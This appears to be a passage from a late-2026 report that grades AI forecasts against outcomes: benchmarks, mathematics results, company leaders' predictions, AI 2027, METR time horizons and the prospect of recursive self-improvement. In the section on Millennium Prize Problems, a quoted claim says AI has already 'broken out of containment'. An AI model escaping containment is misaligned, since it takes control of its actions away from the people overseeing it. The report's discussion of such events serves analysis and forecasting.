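| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
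| Combined yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench miss is larger than it looks, because about two-thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which scored 71.7%. From there, the median forecast implied a rise of 16 points, and the actual rise was nine. Many participants had reasoned that scores climb quickly towards the maximum once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI was a little puzzled by the small rise too, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

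Staff of the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, a scenario of fast AI progress, also took part. Three of them let the organisers publish their names and finished in the top tenth. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, each of the three did worst, relative to other participants, on a question where they had expected too much progress (SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two). Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later.

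Forecasts of AI's impact were wrong in both directions. Forecasters expected revenue to more than triple, and it rose more than sixfold, although the starting figure was out of date. They also expected far more public concern than there was, and gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

This group's accuracy on benchmarks is a problem for the sceptical argument. In January 2025, the first forecasts a sceptic would have discounted were those of young AI enthusiasts who feared extinction and expected human-level AI in five years. Their median forecast for the benchmarks was about right, while the forecasts of the more eminent panel that began work a few months later were much too low.

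### Training for the test

An AI developer can raise a benchmark score without making its model much more useful, for instance by training it on similar problems. SWE-bench Verified was an obvious target because, as Epoch AI notes, Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model, and some people's job is to raise the score. Epoch AI also says that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, where the code can run to millions of lines. In METR's trial, AI tools slowed down experienced programmers even though the models already scored well on programming tests. So when a benchmark score beats a forecast, the forecasters may have been right about how useful AI would be and wrong only about the score.

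However, forecasters knew about training for the test. Several participants in the AI Digest survey gave it as a reason to expect a high score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark where the median forecast turned out too high. Training for the test can explain why scores outpaced usefulness, but it explains much less well why they exceeded the predictions of people who had already allowed for it.

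The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence than benchmark scores, because nobody can train a model on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture, two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among the long-standing problems resolved with substantial help from AI. Before these results, a good reason to distrust FrontierMath was that its problems have known answers. Todd writes that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems of that kind and having new ideas.

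This reply works best for mathematics, and fairly well for programming. A computer can check formal proofs, so a developer can train a model on whether its proofs are correct, using an enormous number of them. Much other work can't be checked this way. When Alexander graded the 2016 survey, the overdue milestones included folding laundry and handling telephone banking as well as a human does. The proofs of 2026 show that benchmark scores reflected a real ability in mathematics, but they are little evidence of AI's ability in a kitchen or a hospital.

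### Which questions get asked

People who write forecasting questions prefer benchmarks that are new, that developers report on, and that still have low scores. They tend to avoid abilities that have not improved in ten years. Averaging the scores on these benchmarks would therefore overstate the progress of AI as a whole.

But this selection does not explain why the forecasts were too low. Forecasters could see the same signs of progress that led someone to ask the question, and they could raise their forecasts accordingly. Selection would produce underestimates only if the question writers knew something about future progress that the forecasters did not.

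The Millennium Prize Problems are also hard to dismiss as a biased test. The Clay Institute chose them for their importance and difficulty, long before anyone expected AI to solve them, and sceptics had adopted them as a test of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues, including the most conservative, would have said that AI was worth panicking about once it started solving Millennium problems or breaking out of containment. Both have now happened, and in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who denied that AI would do such things and now say that nobody ever doubted it.

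A more serious bias comes from scoring forecasts early. AI can beat a 2030 forecast that is too low as early as 2026, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until 2030. Scoring 2030 forecasts before then can therefore reveal underestimates but not overestimates. This problem affects the panel's 2030 forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as well as the 2022 survey of researchers.

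Nearly all the questions about tests in the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey covered fixed dates, so they could be scored whatever the outcome. The exception was the Olympiad question, which asked for the year in which AI would win gold. The organisers could score it in 2025 only because AI had already won. Without that question, the two exercises contain eight forecasts of how AI would do on a test. Five were too low, two were about right and one was too high.

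## How did predictions by AI companies and advocates turn out?

Independent forecasters mostly underestimated AI, but AI companies could still have overestimated it, as synthetic biology's promoters overestimated their field. People who build, sell or campaign about AI have often predicted the right developments but expected them too early. In recent years, the events have usually taken up to about three times as long as they said, though a few claims missed by far more.

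### The first promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, would come in 1978. But by 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

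People often cite early AI predictions as a reason to distrust today's. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined that argument by reading many of the original statements in context. He found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that some of the most quoted examples are weaker than they look. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) still attributes the quotation to Minsky.

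Simon also famously predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This qualifies his prediction about jobs, but his prediction about what machines could do was still wrong in 1980.

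A 1972 survey is probably a better guide to what the field believed than the famous quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later. So more than half were too optimistic, but a large minority expected to wait until after 2022.

The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One of them saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they warned colleagues against another round of inflated expectations. AI's promoters promised human-level machines for about fifteen years, and then embarrassment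 kept most of them quiet for the next twenty, contrary to the common story that they have made such promises every decade since the 1950s.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the early optimism in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus took the inside view, arguing that the programming methods of the time could not produce general intelligence. Researchers who replied often misdescribed his argument. Today's systems learn from data instead, so his criticism doesn't directly apply to them. But extending a measured trend, as modern forecasters do, doesn't fully protect against error either. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the growth of computing power and confidently expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computing power did keep growing, but his forecast was at least twelve years early, even if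 ChatGPT counts as humanlike.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then working for Google, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, which The New Republic reports but many retellings leave out.

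The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could read scans, but his advice depended on how hospitals work, and he was not an expert on that.

Hinton's advice was bad, because it steered students away from a good career. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that scores well-known predictions. Gans reports that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average that year, over 48% more than in 2015.

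The forecast about ability also failed. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that most radiology models look for one condition in one kind of image, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a radiologist's day. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. Regulators require a new approval when a developer retrains a model, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

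Hinton admitted in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate that he was off by about a factor of three, which would move the date to 2031. The ten years he allowed as a hedge have now also passed.

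Gans calls radiologists the canary in the coal mine because their job looked the most exposed to AI, so its survival should reassure everyone else. This argument is reasonable but limited, because most AI tools in hospitals are narrow image classifiers, and radiologists have not yet worked much with more general models.

Driverless cars were late too. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. That took about eight years, 1.6 times as long as he had predicted. Elon Musk's prediction was much further off. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla started its first paid service in June 2025, in Austin, with a small fleet and an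 employee in each car.

### Smarter than any human, and agents at work

Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, rated this mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, though she noted that grading is difficult because models are so much better at some things than others. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", a phrase he had also used about robotaxis. The end of 2026 is less than four weeks away. AI has solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its models are still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

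Sam Altman wrote more cautiously in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies", according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. Strictly, a statement that something may happen cannot be wrong, but readers surely took it as a prediction.

Programmers began to use agents heavily in 2025. By September, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million. General-purpose agents that book travel or handle spreadsheets struggled to find users. The best evidence on company output comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which covers 300 million work events at 718 firms. It compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times to separate the tools' effect from other changes. Agents made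 programmers more productive at writing code, but the gain did not fully carry through to finished software or employment. Colleagues took longer to review the code, sent more of it back and commented on it more. Altman's forecast for programming was therefore roughly right about when agents would arrive, but too early about their effect on output. Altman said in August 2026 that he avoids using OpenAI's own coding agent, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

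### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most closely watched of these claims on 10 March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code he meant, and he said programmers would still have to decide what to build and check that the design was secure. Anthropic sells a coding tool, so this was a forecast of AI's impact by someone with a commercial interest in promoting it.

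Seven months later, the AI safety group Redwood Research checked Amodei's forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that it had probably failed, even on the most favourable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code. AI was writing about 90% of the code on some teams but closer to half across the company, counting only code that engineers had merged (added to the shared codebase). Amodei had meanwhile said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research worried more about this reluctance to admit a miss than about the miss itself. It expected the forecast to take nine to fifteen months to come true.

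In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of code across Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). But the company's own count, from May, was "more than 80%" of merged code. Unless the two figures measure different things, Cherny was exaggerating. The discrepancy illustrates why Redwood Research had already advised readers to trust Anthropic's precise published figures over offhand remarks by its staff.

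AI's share of new code is lower outside Anthropic. Google put its own share at 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which adds that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. JetBrains, which makes programming software, came closest by surveying more than 15,000 professional developers on the question in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). Cross (2026) reports the result in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*.

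| Whose code | When | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Anthropic, merged code | October 2025 | About 50% (Redwood Research's estimate) |
| Anthropic, merged code | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Google, new code | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% |
| Developers in a survey by the software company Sonar | 2025 | 42%, including code that AI helped with significantly |
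| Developers in the JetBrains survey | May–July 2026 | 47% |

Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic had apparently not quite reached 90%, so the slippage was at least 2.3 times even the six-month end of Amodei's range. The forecast was still far from true across the industry after more than fifteen months. Dismissing it as hype would also have been wrong, because a share that rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in about fifteen months is closer to what Amodei described than to business as usual.

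The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it does. By the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. Redwood Research had guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People who took "90% of the code" in 2025 to mean "90% of the job" expected much more than Amodei had forecast.

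Amodei's newer predictions are still unresolved. In January 2026 he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, and that period ends next month. In March 2025 he said he was 70 or 80% confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. The four years end in March 2029.

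### Hits, near misses and promoters who were too cautious

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed, those by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman. The one hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Even that mark is generous, because Yudkowsky, who campaigns against building advanced AI, had only committed to a chance of at least 16%, against his opponent's 8%. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025, and by those grades nine overestimated AI progress. One of the other three was by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, who correctly predicted that AI would fail most of a list of hard tasks.

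These are poor samples for estimating a failure rate. The ledger consists of the most striking predictions, and Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. Grading by deadline also gives the same mark to a prediction that comes true a few months late as to one that never comes true. The AI engineer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false, but AI solved one nine months after the deadline, decades before the median AI researcher had expected.

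Some promoters' forecasts were right or too cautious, but lists of hype leave them out. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who invests in AI, thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. Todd names him among the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about twelve hours on METR's usual test, which requires success half the time.

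OpenAI forecast in 2025 that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the forecast was far too low, even though OpenAI had reason to exaggerate.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that warns about fast AI progress, published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. The group has no AI model to sell, but its standing rises if people believe it, so its forecasts belong closer to the promoters' than to a survey respondent's. It included numbers in the scenario so that people could check them.

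In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the predictions from their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario and found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%. At 65%, an event that the scenario placed ten months ahead would take a little over fifteen months, so the slippage is about 1.5 times the predicted time. At 75%, it is about 1.3 times.

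Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario expected AI to improve from 72% to 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model had reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on AI's contribution to AI research was behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

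The exact percentage depends on how the forecasters chose to grade their predictions. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in the forecast they had meant to show, but 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous curve on the graph they shared in 2025. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to stop it from dominating. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 75% in February. The forecasters were grading themselves, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the less flattering method.

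In October, Todd put the pace at 70–90%. In the scenario's defence, he points out that it described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median. In April 2025 their median date for AI that could do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer was roughly 2028, about a year later than in the scenario, so they would have expected reality to run somewhat behind it.

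### Six months that took up to eighteen

Todd's summary is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to eighteen. He thinks they were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only by a little.

Todd offers this as a rule of thumb, not a count of scored claims. It fits Altman's forecast about agents, but it fits Amodei's forecast for Anthropic's own code only if the company had passed 90% by September 2026, eighteen months after he spoke. It doesn't fit Amodei's forecast for the whole industry or any of Musk's. It also leaves out claims that never come true, which makes the leaders look more accurate than they are. The rule seems fair for companies' forecasts about their own software a few months ahead.

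### Revenue, growth and jobs

Synthetic biology's promoters were most clearly wrong about sales, whereas AI revenue has exceeded some forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI 2027, which many readers thought extreme, had the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. One of the scenario's graders later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had exceeded the scenario by a growing margin since February. Todd's forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year was higher than most, and he now thinks it may be too high.

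These forecasts came from outsiders and the AI Futures Project, not from the AI companies. They were also about revenue, whereas Ginkgo's financiers had promised billions in cash flow, the money left after expenses. An AI company can beat revenue forecasts and still lose money.

Growth and employment have barely changed. Todd and most other forecasters expected this. Altman said in March 2026 that almost every company making layoffs blames AI "whether or not it really is about AI", according to Fortune. Young workers may be the exception. A Stanford study found in August 2026 that their employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 19% relative to less exposed occupations. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so it is too early to judge his forecast, which runs until 2030.

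Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

### Promoters and independents compared

Sorting the forecasts by who made them and what they were about shows where the two fields can be compared.

| Forecaster and subject | AI | Synthetic biology |
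|---|---|---|
| Promoter, capability | Usually too early. Recent forecasts slipped by a factor of about 1 to 3, and Simon's on chess by 4. A few were too cautious. | Mixed, from few cases. Researchers fully met 4 of 7 two-year DNA milestones and none of 10 in data science, and the yeast genome took over 11 times as long as forecast. |
| Promoter, impact | Mostly missed: radiologists, robotaxis, 90% of code. **Little evidence** on companies' own revenue forecasts. | Mostly missed: Ginkgo, Amyris and Zymergen. In the related field of cultured meat, 10 of 90 launch dates were right. |
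| Independent, capability | Mostly too low, and in mathematics by decades. | **Almost no evidence.** |
| Independent, impact | Too low on revenue and use at work, about right on growth and jobs, too high on public concern. | **Little evidence**: one market research firm's sales forecast, nearly three times too high. |

AI and synthetic biology look most alike in their promoters' forecasts of impact. In both fields, people with something to sell predicted that hospitals, drivers, manufacturers or shoppers would change their habits by a certain date, and they mostly didn't. Synthetic biology also has more evidence on this kind of forecast than on any other kind.

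AI has a long record of independent capability forecasts, while synthetic biology has almost none because nobody ran tournaments or large surveys on what engineered cells would be able to do. Some of the AI forecasts that people most want to discount, such as surveys of researchers on human-level AI, are independent forecasts.

Promoters' capability forecasts are the hardest to compare. The most precise figure for synthetic biology comes from a single yeast project, and EBRC's milestones mostly described work already under way. Several of the AI claims, such as Musk's, had no defined test, so including them in this row is generous.

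## Do accurate short-run forecasts make long-run forecasts credible?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development. A sceptic can accept the whole record of short-run AI forecasts and still doubt this one, because forecasts of next year's benchmark scores concern tests that already exist, and nobody has a test for whether AI can replace the best researchers.

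In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they want the whole industry to pause.

This is a short-run forecast, since it falls due in about a year, but it has the main weakness of a long-run forecast because nothing like what it predicts has happened before. A forecast's time horizon probably matters less than whether it extends something people have already measured.

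### Where the 2027 date comes from

The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

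They then reran the model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median date of February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) gave July or September 2027. Extending an Anthropic chart of the share of its research that AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

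The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because several depend on the same few months at one company. Lifland and colleagues say that the staff reports may be too optimistic, and that they themselves published quickly and may have made modelling errors. The dates also move a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, which suggests a margin of error of more than a year.

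Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For the same reason, investors could not check Zymergen's billion-dollar market estimate, although METR, unlike Zymergen, had no product to sell.

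### Getting the easy steps right

Synthetic biology is a reason not to trust a field's larger promises just because it meets its technical milestones. Researchers fully met four of seven two-year DNA milestones while the field's best-known companies were failing on price, manufacturing and demand. Someone could have forecast every milestone correctly without foreseeing the failure of a company like Zymergen.

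The 2022 forecasting tournament was partly designed to find out whether short-run accuracy is a guide to long-run judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

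This leaves a gap in the case for trusting long-run forecasts, but it is weak evidence that short-run and long-run accuracy are unrelated. A participant could score well on many of the 38 questions by expecting little to change. The comparison also used views on risk rather than capability forecasts, and someone can expect powerful AI soon and think it will be safe.

Within AI, short-run accuracy may be linked to long-run forecasts. One tournament question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The experts had also given much higher odds than the superforecasters had to the AI test results that later happened. But this compares only two groups on one subject, and the 2030 question is still open.

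### AI as a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument that AI's effects will lag behind its abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They separated invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people and organisations using those products). The speed of each stage is limited in its own way, so they expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

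AI may well find promising drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years because regulators and doctors need to know that a drug is safe, and better scores on a chemistry benchmark would not shorten a trial.

So AI's short-run capability record is little evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was a poor reason to agree with them. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 are a poor reason to disagree.

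They have since changed their emphasis. The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI improves explosively. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break in the trend, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and that they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think that people and organisations will limit the pace of change. The claim about slow effects therefore still stands, but with an exception that covers recursive self-improvement, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

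The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names recursive self-improvement as the main disagreement between the two camps. The group expects self-improvement to produce models so capable that most arguments about bottlenecks become irrelevant.

### Can AI do open-ended research?

Narayanan and Kapoor also tested the exception. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes how they and a larger team gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both.

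The two agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When an AI reviewer pointed out problems, they mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. A reader also fairly objected that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, may come from the software that managed the agents and could be easy to fix.

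If AI remains weak at one part of research, that part will limit how much research as a whole speeds up. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. When AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only about twice as fast.

The 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic is about what this formula gives if AI did two-fifths of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest. A company on its way to full automation would also reach a 1.7-fold speed-up at some point, so the argument can't be settled from this figure alone.

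Narayanan objects to reading too much into the Anthropic chart that Lifland and colleagues extended. The chart's highest level of automation was still at 0%, and he doubts that even 100% would cause a sudden change. He points out that many software teams have come close to having AI write all their code and still need engineers. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI.

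### Why the rate of progress matters

The sceptic's argument is weaker against forecasts that extend a measured trend, because any long-run forecast based on a trend depends on its speed. If forecasters repeatedly underestimate progress, they are probably assuming too slow a rate, and their errors will grow the further ahead they forecast.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time needed to reach a target horizon is d × log₂(T/H), where d is the doubling time, T the target and H the present horizon. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that happens in autumn 2028. At seven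 months each, roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025, it happens in mid-2030. If the faster rate holds, a forecast based on the older one would be wrong by almost two years.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

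Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different flaw using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He reports that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the older growth look more impressive than it was, but it matters less for growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

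The largest uncertainty is what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon would be enough. The same formula predicts a time horizon of one month of work in September 2027 and one century in autumn 2030. They turned to other measures partly because the required horizon is unknown.

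### Capabilities that speed up research

AI research also differs from most uses of AI because better AI can improve it directly. A better programming model can help write the software that trains its successor, whereas a better yeast strain does not design the next one. AI companies can use these improvements without waiting for hospitals or regulators, so the delay between capability and impact may be shorter there than usual.

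Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, two large parts of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is useful evidence that no such limit applies yet, but bottlenecks often appear only once other work speeds up enough to run into them.

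### A harder thing to measure

METR has also warned that AI's abilities are getting harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, forecast in January 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, though the new tasks are harder and the two figures aren't directly comparable.

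The range around the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and the model could do most of the shorter ones. At the current rate, that range covers about a year of progress, so a forecast could be off by a year and the measurement would hardly show it.

Tasks without checkable answers are a larger problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so progress on them is slower but hasn't stopped. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a likely reason. Progress on several measures sped up when companies began training models to reason in 2024,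 but this training works best where a computer can check the answer.

Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the best-known charts exaggerate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published data on work inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's.

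The 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or eighteen months at METR's rate. If real work stayed eighteen months behind the benchmarks, long-run forecasts would need only a modest delay. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if this continues, the benchmark rate is the wrong one for forecasting AI research.

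### Amara's law

The futurist Roy Amara's law is that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run ones. Sceptics sometimes cite it as a reason to discount forecasts of what AI will do in the next few years.

Independent forecasts of AI do not fit the first half of the law. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated test results, mathematics, revenue and use at work. Todd attributes part of this to forecasters adding a fixed amount to a score that is doubling, which makes their forecasts too low from the start.

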